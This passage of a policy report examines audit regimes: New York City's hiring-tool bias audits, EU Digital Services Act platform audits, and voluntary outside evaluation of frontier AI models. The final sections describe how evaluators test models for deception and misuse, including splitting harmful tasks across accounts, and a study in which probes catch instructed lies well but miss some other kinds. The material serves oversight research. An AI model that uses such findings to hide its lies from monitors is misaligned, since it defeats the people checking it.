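The researchers found audit reports for about 5% of the employers, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use automated tools, or might have decided that its tools did not meet the law's definition. It might not have heard of the law or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted the report where nobody could find it. An employer with no visible notice might have sent one directly to applicants. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

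Of the 26 employers that responded, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that self-exemption was common. The group was small and chose to answer, so the proportion may not hold for other employers. Another company said that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply, so the law may have reduced reliance on hiring software in some places. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because employers do not have to measure the bias of the people who review applications instead.

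Later searches also turned up few audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although almost all of these companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software ranks or filters applicants automatically, though much of it does, and not every large company hires in New York City. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

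### Why an employer might hide a result

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many, and perhaps most, hiring tools on the market have ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered but then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

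Lawyers may have good reason to advise against publication. The fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 in a year. Publishing an unfavourable audit, however, gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. If an employer estimates that it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine for a year if it doesn't publish, the expected cost is about $5,500. If publishing would raise its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by 1 percentage point, the expected cost of publishing would be $20,000, so an employer that cared only about money would keep the report private.

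According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. In December 2025, however, New York State amended its human rights law to cover this kind of discrimination explicitly. An employer with a poor impact ratio now faces less risk from federal agencies but perhaps more from claims under state law.

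In the larger collection of reports, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This looks less favourable to the tools, but it does not contradict the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios. It also shows that some employers publish unflattering results. Neither collection can show how biased the city's hiring tools are overall, because nobody knows which audits are missing.

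### What auditors said about the work

Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews between July 2023 and January 2024. The first obstacle was often that clients questioned whether the law applied to them and whether an audit was worth the money. Answering yes could create work for the auditor but might also annoy the client, and answering no meant losing the job.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the records, and the law does not require the vendor to hand them over. One auditor described the vendor as the main adversary. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from getting data they needed. The calculations may be simple, but negotiating for data can make an audit much slower.

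Some clients had never recorded the race or sex of applicants, and a few believed this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said some still inferred them from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half women, because the US population is split that way.

The auditor also has considerable freedom to choose which records to analyse. One interviewee said it would be very easy to pick rows that gave excellent results, though they would not do so themselves. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit may leave out data from certain periods as long as the report discloses it. Nobody routinely repeats the calculations the way the back-checkers did in Gujarat, so a reader has little way to tell whether the auditor picked records to improve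 the results.

### The state comptroller's review

The law does not require the department to search for violations. Enforcement relies mostly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The gap suggests that the city could have found many more problems without new powers, although the 17 instances are not proven violations.

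DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement ineffective and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. More careful reviews would fix only part of the problem. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Outside researchers also know least about these employers.

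The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it has an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement, but others expect it too. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. It also advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

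As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In August 2026, a legal paper from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the comptroller's report as the main development in New York City. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees but does not change the audits.

### Audits for those who volunteer

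When employers can decide that they are exempt, audits go mainly to those that want one. About a month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from vendors, which the law does not cover. A vendor can use a favourable audit to reassure customers, and one analysis of pooled data may serve several of them. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Another employer published an audit with a long statement that, in its opinion, its tool did not need one. Cautious companies like this may well need outside scrutiny the least.

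Self-selection can distort the results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 employers use hiring software, and 20 of them have tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the other 80 employers publish an audit but only 2 of these 20 do, the public will see 42 reports, 2 of which show a problem. The failure rate will appear to be about 5% when it is actually 20%. More auditors or cheaper audits would not correct this, because employers with poor results would still avoid publishing.

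A shortage of auditors does not seem to be the main cause of the low numbers. Some employers may have had to wait for an auditor in 2023, but only 11 firms produced all the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and a standard calculation is easy to repeat for another client. Companies have much less room to judge for themselves whether a law covers them if it sets coverage by computing power and revenue, as Illinois does for AI developers, or lets a regulator designate the companies.

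Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight employers say they give the result. This would bring in many low-stakes tools and increase the demand for audits, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by describing their hiring process differently. Both Wright's and Gerchick's teams also want employers to file their audit reports in a central public collection, so that missing reports are easier to notice.

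The city could go further and require every employer that uses such software to file either an audit or a short signed explanation of why it is exempt. Inspectors, who currently have no list to sample from, could then check a random sample of the explanations, which would cost far less than auditing every tool. Bills in the state legislature would instead cover tools that the city's law misses and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips.

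## Annual audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which services need a yearly audit, whereas employers in New York can largely decide for themselves whether they need one. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It made its first designations in 2023 and had made 28 by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

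The Digital Services Act's audits are the closest precedent in existing law for the yearly audits that Illinois will require of AI developers. Nineteen services published audit reports in late 2024 and 23 in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) names only two services that owed a report and had not published one by December 2025, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audits look. Coverage is close to complete, and the audits differ mainly in depth.

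### Who audits the platforms

Under Article 37 of the act, the company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the limits on that choice. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters it audits. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The ten-year limit is looser than Gujarat's three-year limit for audit firms, and no auditor can reach it before 2033.

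According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the ban on other services extends to every firm in the auditor's network. The auditor also needs expertise in risk management, in technical systems and in the social risks that the act covers. Several organisations may pool their expertise, but each must be independent. Zornetta expects these conditions to leave platforms with few auditors to choose from.

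The table shows who audited the first 19 services, and which of them changed auditor in the second round.

| First-round auditor | Services | Reports | Changes in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat | 10 (53%) | None |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 4 (21%) | None |
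| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | 3 (16%) | AliExpress left |
| FTI Consulting | X | 1 (5%) | X moved to BDO |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 1 (5%) | None |

Zornetta credits EY with nine audits but names ten platforms. The count of ten agrees with *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), which attributes 17 of the 19 reports (89%) to three Big Four firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

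### What the auditor has to establish

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out how to conduct the audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which is the highest level in financial auditing, as Tremau's *The DSA Audits*, a vendor's guide to the draft rules, explains. This requires them to verify the platform's statements independently, whereas limited assurance mostly involves checking that the platform's own account makes sense.

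How much testing that takes depends on three risks, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists from the draft. Inherent risk, I, is the chance that a service of this type would break a rule if nothing stopped it. Control risk, C, is the chance that the platform's own controls would miss the breach, and detection risk, D, is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Auditing textbooks multiply them to get the chance, R, that a breach escapes everyone:

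R = I × C × D.

Suppose I is 40% and C is 50%. An auditor willing to accept a 2% chance of a missed breach must keep D at or below 10%. If the platform has no working controls, C is 100%, and the auditor must test enough to bring D down to 5%.

The regulation leaves most of the method to the auditor. Samples must be representative, and the platform may not influence them, but Zornetta notes that the regulation sets no standard sample sizes and does not define a material error. The auditor has to test algorithms only if other procedures leave reasonable doubts. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes a provision that any verdict other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable for carrying them out.

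### How thoroughly auditors tested

Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* divides the act into 178 obligations, of which an average of 109 were out of scope for each service in the first round, leaving about 69. The 19 reports totalled almost 3,000 pages, or a little over two pages for each obligation in scope. Length is a poor measure of effort, though. The longest report, on X, had 350 pages partly because FTI included every article of the act.

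Auditors can test a platform's controls, such as its approval procedures, or do substantive testing, which examines outcomes, such as a sample of decisions to remove posts. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), substantive testing, alone or combined with tests of controls, accounts for 79.5% of the audit procedures. The risk formula would imply a similarly high share for platforms whose controls are new and unreliable.

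Some of the work done under that label was light, however. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and showed little sign of independent testing. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives an example from EY's audit of Facebook. EY said it checked whether people who report illegal content get a confirmation by inspecting one submission, for which a receipt had been sent automatically.

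If one report in ten received no receipt, a single random test would have a 10% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 90% for the 22 tests in the earlier sampling example. One test may be enough if the same software answers every report in the same way, but not if the result varies with the type of content, the language or the user's device. Holznagel could not tell from the audit reports whether auditors had tried such variations. German law once had a similar audit provision, under which testers sent platforms a substantial number of notices and recorded what happened.

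The second-round results differ sharply between obligations. The table gives the share of reports with each verdict, from KPMG's analysis.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Publish the number of users | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
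| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on whether they replied promptly, which auditors can check against time stamps and message templates. They rarely failed platforms on systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, but they also gave few clean verdicts on them. Even within a single article of the act, 87% of verdicts were positive on keeping the documents behind a risk assessment, but only 32% were positive on the assessment itself.

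Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure when they examined systemic risks. They checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch had required an assessment.

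### Recommender systems and generative AI

Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, should be a good test of an audit's depth. Judging them takes technical skill and internal data, and the act entitles auditors to the data. Between 13% and 25% of verdicts on the rules specific to these systems were negative in the first round of audits, and none were in the second.

Those rules mainly concern disclosure and choice. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. EY compared YouTube's internal documents and code with its published explanation and found that the main factors matched. This shows that the explanation is accurate, but it does not show whether the system steers teenagers towards harmful videos. EY also wrote that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring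 of the algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but did not keep the setting on. A tester with an ordinary account could have found this problem in minutes, but Holznagel notes that EY did not raise it.

Results from different auditors are also hard to compare. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that auditors had different expectations and used different terms for the same rules on recommender systems. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they interpreted the rule differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

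Platforms have since begun to cover generative AI in their own risk assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all types of harm in 2026. Google added the risks that people use AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly focused on images made elsewhere. The Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images.

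An auditor who checks only procedure could confirm that X has assessed this risk. To judge whether the assessment is sound, the auditor would have to run a model evaluation to find out how often Grok produces such images. Similarly, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% automatically, but it is unclear how many others it missed. An auditor could estimate that by examining a random sample of unlabelled videos.

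These questions will be central to the audit of ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 because it can search the web in response to a prompt. It gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. If the timing matches the first round, the first audit report on ChatGPT will probably appear in 2028.

### The dispute over benchmarks

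Auditors blame some of the shallow work on the law, which uses words such as "timely" and "proportionate" without defining them. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation and left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. Facebook defined a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. EY could then check whether Facebook met that deadline, but not whether the deadline was short enough. KPMG complained that many platforms' benchmarks were too ambiguous to test, and has called for more guidance on systemic risks.

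Holznagel rejects the excuse. He argues that the act tells auditors to assess compliance with the law, which they cannot do without deciding what it requires. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he thinks this would help settle what the law means. FTI did some of this interpretation in its audit of X, where it used published readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were clear.

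His proposal is a sound reading of the law, but an auditor whom the platform can replace would find it hard to carry out. An auditor who interprets "timely" as 24 hours may lose the client to one who accepts 72. A benchmark from the Commission would bind every auditor and remove that reason to be lenient.

The first reports had some value despite these weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the published material the most comprehensive and independent analysis yet of the largest platforms. The reports also revealed internal standards that outsiders can criticise. For instance, Facebook counted a user as frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours in the country concerned.

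### Obligations under investigation

An open investigation is a strong warning sign and would attract more audit work under risk-based selection. Most auditors instead responded to investigations by giving no conclusion. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised them to do this in many cases. In the first round, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on 6 for TikTok. Both sets included provisions on the protection of minors and systemic risks. Overall, 9 of the 19 reports left several obligations without a conclusion.

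EY said it left out a conclusion because the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel notes that Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation. Confidentiality might justify removing passages from the public version, but not leaving out the conclusion. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Auditors seldom see all the evidence, and they could state that limit next to their conclusion.

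FTI did give conclusions on matters under investigation at X, and it was the only first-round auditor to return negative verdicts on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data use but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard and did not consider that it might create risks of its own.

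X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation and no negative verdict on any single obligation.

This looks like opinion shopping, though X's motives are not public and the act allows a company to change auditors at any time. There is little sign that the other platforms were looking for lenient auditors, since 17 of the 19 kept theirs. But most of them already had an auditor who followed the industry group's advice, so they had less reason to look for another.

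### Later rounds

Auditors reported better compliance in the second round than in the first. Positive verdicts on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Most services still received a negative overall verdict (84% in the first round and 83% in the second), even though auditors found that they had met most of their obligations.

Some of the improvement may come from how KPMG counted. Its shares of positive, positive with comments, and negative conclusions add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, a platform's record can improve when its auditor withholds a negative conclusion, as may have happened at X. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

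Other results worsened. The share of negative verdicts on whether services promptly told people what happened to their reports rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia had been the only service without a negative verdict, but it then had the highest share of them, with the same auditor. That auditor judged whole articles of the act, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article, which may exaggerate the change.

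Platforms had published only some of the third-round reports by 1 December 2026. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) explains that auditors have more to cover this time, including a code of conduct on disinformation for companies that signed it and new rules on giving researchers data. The Commission has supplied some of the missing benchmarks. Under its non-binding July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, asking users their age is not enough, and location tracking, microphones and cameras should be off by default.

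Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors. The guidelines probably don't explain this rating, because FTI had given the same one a year earlier and had also been the strictest auditor in the first round.

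### Audit findings and the Commission's decisions

The Commission reaches its own conclusions about the same companies, which offer a rough check on the auditors. The table compares the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's for four services.

| Service | Audit reports | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Negative on systemic risk in 2024; no negative verdict on any obligation in 2025 | €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules |
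| AliExpress | No conclusion on systemic risk in 2024 | €550 million fine in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| TikTok | No conclusion on systemic risk, minors or the advertising archive in 2024 | Binding commitments on advertising in 2025; preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | €200 million fine in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment |

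The clearest contradiction concerns X. Zornetta notes that FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that the company met its duty to give outside researchers access to data. The Commission found that X had breached this duty and fined it partly for that. So even the most critical auditor of the first round could miss a violation by relying on the company's procedures. Researchers who had tried to get the data would have been a better source.

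The auditors of AliExpress and TikTok did not contradict the Commission, because they had given no conclusion on several of the most important matters. TikTok can still contest the preliminary finding that the Commission announced against it in November (European Commission, 2026). These cases cannot show how accurate the audits are in general, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem. Nobody has checked a random sample of positive verdicts the way Gujarat's back-checkers did.

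Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes further preliminary findings, from November 2026, on Temu's measures against illegal products. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritize them for physical checks. It required safety test reports for very few products and often did not read the ones it received. Traders whose shops it closed for breaking the rules could keep selling through other shops. An auditor who checked only that Temu had listed its risks and matched each with a countermeasure could have missed all of this.

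The Commission is evaluating the whole act. It opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

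## Frontier AI evaluation without a mandate: who is examined now

The companies that train the most capable AI models still mostly decide whether outsiders examine them, whereas large platforms in the EU must be audited. Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028. In the meantime, a small group of specialised organisations and government institutes tests frontier models, usually under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately. Most of this work is model evaluation, which seldom involves judging whether the developer meets a standard.

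### The evaluators and their staff

Among the best-known private evaluators, METR tests how much AI models can accomplish on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio studies biological risks and Irregular focuses on security. Governments also run institutes that test models, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while CAISI had substantially fewer resources. The three staff figures total about 140 to 170 people, perhaps half of the few hundred in the field. Some of them probably do research or build new tests, so fewer are free to examine a developer at any one time.

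Demand has grown since then. Illinois passed its audit law, and in September 2026 several developers promised to host evaluators or hire outside auditors. Incidents during tests at two developers in 2026 involved the same outside evaluator, another sign that the work is concentrated among few evaluators.

The developer controls what evaluators see and when. Most get only the access any paying customer has. Those who test a model before release rarely start more than a few weeks ahead, and some have only days. Developers often decline to rule out training future models on the test questions, which would spoil the questions for later use. Google DeepMind's reports often mention outside testers without naming them.

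An evaluator that publishes a damaging finding may lose access to the developer's next model. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research and wrote about outside risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, says that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. Such a loss would do more harm to an organisation that exists mainly to test unreleased models.

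### How evaluators set priorities

Evaluators cannot take every job. According to Brundage and colleagues, when deciding which to take, they consider how risky a system is likely to be and how much they would learn from examining it, for example by trying a new kind of access. This account rests largely on the authors' own experience, not on a survey, and several of them work for evaluators.

An evaluator that chooses systems by how much it expects to learn may examine different ones than it would under the risk-based selection described earlier. Suppose two developers have equally risky models, but one offers access to its model's internal workings while the other offers only the public interface. The evaluator will learn more from the first, so it examines the more open developer. This is reasonable in a young field, because a method that works at one company may later work at others. But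 it does little for coverage, since a developer with more to hide can make itself less interesting to evaluators by restricting access.

Evaluators may also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. A small non-profit that criticises a developer could be sued for far more than its fee, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might sensibly turn down such work. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as the auditor and the developer don't both escape liability for the same harm.

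At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most established relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also used outside testers but disclosed less about them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release, although Buck lists a CAISI evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such testing also faces legal barriers, because China restricts the transfer of certain data abroad and US rules can block deals that would give Chinese organisations access to American AI technology.

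Companies that sell little to the public have even less reason to volunteer for an outside assessment. A business customer might insist on one before buying an AI system, but Safe Superintelligence, an example given by Brundage and colleagues, has not made selling products a priority.

Even at the most open developers, evaluators mostly test for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and for deception. They seldom see systems that a developer uses only internally, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. Some safeguards are also hard to test by arrangement with the developer. For example, a criminal might split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the developer would notice, a tester has to look like an ordinary user, and may have to break the developer's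 terms of use.

Some groups use public information to rate developers without waiting for their permission, and must decide how to treat a company that discloses little. AI Lab Watch, one such project, initially gave Google a poor security rating partly because the company had published little about its security. Buck reports that some Google DeepMind staff thought this made the ratings less credible. But if raters replace missing information with their best guess, a company that performs worse than they expect gets a better rating by staying silent. Buck leans towards penalising companies for not giving access, even though the ratings would then no longer be plain estimates of risk.

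Comparing companies puts pressure on the weakest developer but also makes each developer more reluctant to share information. METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers several developers, hard to use for ranking them.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. It describes how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet the act, as Brundage and colleagues explain.

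Signatories must test a model for systemic risks (severe risks that could spread widely) and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it for those risks. After release, they must give outside evaluators access to help monitor the model in use.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through a full assessment. This saves effort on minor updates, though the developer initially makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer looked early enough but could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

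The exception for a failed search is sensible when evaluators are scarce, since otherwise a shortage could stop a company from releasing a safe model. But it also weakens developers' incentive to offer evaluators good terms. A developer that offers a low fee, shallow access and strict limits on publication may get no applicants, because evaluators prefer work that teaches them something, and it could then claim the exception. Regulators would need to look at the terms of the offer, as well as how long it was open, to tell whether the search failed because evaluators were scarce or because the terms were poor.

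As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code, which would have brought in evaluators. They still have to comply with the AI Act, but most of the developers that outsiders examined least had not signed.

### What makes one audit expensive

Staff are the main cost of an evaluation. Examining a frontier developer can require machine-learning engineers, security specialists, biologists and social scientists, and few organisations employ all of them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared typical US salaries in nine fields that require audits. A software engineer specialising in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, earned about $150,000 to $182,000 a year, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant.

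Deep access also costs money before any testing begins. Lawyers have to agree on what the auditor may see, and the developer may have to provide monitored computers or a secure room at its offices. The auditor often needs several versions of a model, including one without safeguards to test what would happen if the safeguards failed.

Technical problems waste some of the remaining time. Brundage and colleagues describe tests that run for hours and then fail because of a fault in the developer's interface, and query limits that make large tests very slow. Overloaded developers have switched testers to a weaker version of the model without telling them. An update halfway through an evaluation can make the earlier results useless.

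In early 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how many people it would take to examine a single model. The table shows some of their estimates for that time, and for one to three years later if AI turned out to carry high risks.

| Task | Staff in early 2024 | Staff one to three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the developer manages quality | 1 for 2–8 weeks | 1–3 for 2–8 weeks |
| Try to provoke bad behaviour with a few hand-written prompts | Fewer than 3 for a week | 2–5 for a week |
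| Test cybersecurity | Fewer than 5 for a month | 2–5 for a month |
| Study how people use the model | Fewer than 5 for a month | 10–100 for a month |
| Assess wider effects on society | 1–5 for a month | 10–100 for a month |
| Judge the results of all the model tests | Fewer than 2 for a month | 3–20 for a month |

They expected two further tasks to each need 10 to 100 people for a month. In one, experts on weapons and similar dangers spend a long time trying to get help from the model. In the other, testers build tools around the model, or study its internal workings, to find out what it can do and what it tends to do.

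Four tasks, each taking 10 to 100 people a month, would require 40 to 400 person-months per model. If the field had 300 specialists who did nothing else, their 3,600 person-months a year would cover 90 models at the low estimate and 9 at the high estimate. Developers release many models and updates each year, so at the high estimate evaluators would have to leave most of them out. Stein and colleagues called their figures rough, and the tenfold range mainly reflects how little anyone knew in 2024.

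They also estimated how many people a public auditing body would need, based on staffing at other regulators. The US aviation regulator had about 29 staff on comparable work for every $1 billion of industry revenue. At the $25 billion they assumed for US generative AI, the same ratio gives about 720 people. The ratio for medical devices gives about 160, and the one for credit ratings about 5. They judged AI to be closer to the high-risk industries and concluded that a public body might need hundreds of staff. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor measure of the work. If AI revenue doubled, the estimate would double too, even if developers released no more models.

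Buck questions whether outsiders should do so much testing. He separates generating facts, such as by running a test or trying to break into a network, from analysing existing evidence. The two take different skills, and he sees little benefit in having one organisation do both. When risks become serious, he expects that developers will have to produce all but a small share of the relevant facts themselves.

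If he is right, a small workforce could cover much more, because reviewing a developer's test takes less time than repeating it. But any false figures in the developer's evidence, like those in Gujarat's pollution audits, would carry over into the review, so someone would need to repeat at least a sample of the tests.

### Exchange rates between access, data and computing

Goyal and colleagues, whose simulated auditors appeared earlier, also measured how much of one resource could replace another. Let Q(a, n, c) be the quality of an audit with access a, n queries to the model and computing power c. Two packages of resources are interchangeable for a task if

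Q(a₁, n₁, c₁) = Q(a₂, n₂, c₂).

They measured Q by training a simulated auditor, called a probe, with each package, and repeated each combination 64 times.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, and let the probe see between 4 and 100 responses at a time. For all but the smaller probes, more responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers, the successive stages of its calculation, cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, an auditor who sees enough of them has little need for access to its layers.

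The results were quite different for catching a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had, so an auditor with only that access could not compensate by collecting more data. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the probe's score on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data added little.

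The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The probe had to classify each reply as a lie or not. The table gives average scores.

| What the probe could use | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

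A single internal layer was therefore worth more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, so a developer could keep most of its model private without weakening the audit much. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The trade-off between access and data differed between models, however, so an access rule based on one model could easily be wrong for another. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for a Mistral model but by only 0.08 for a Google model, and with the Mistral model more data could make up for the missing layers.

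These scores came from lies that a model told on instruction. On other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something, the same probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. For some lies it fell to about 0.5. More training data often made a probe slightly worse at catching new kinds of lies, probably because it learned features peculiar to the lies in its training data. An auditor with every resource the study considered could therefore still miss the lies that matter.

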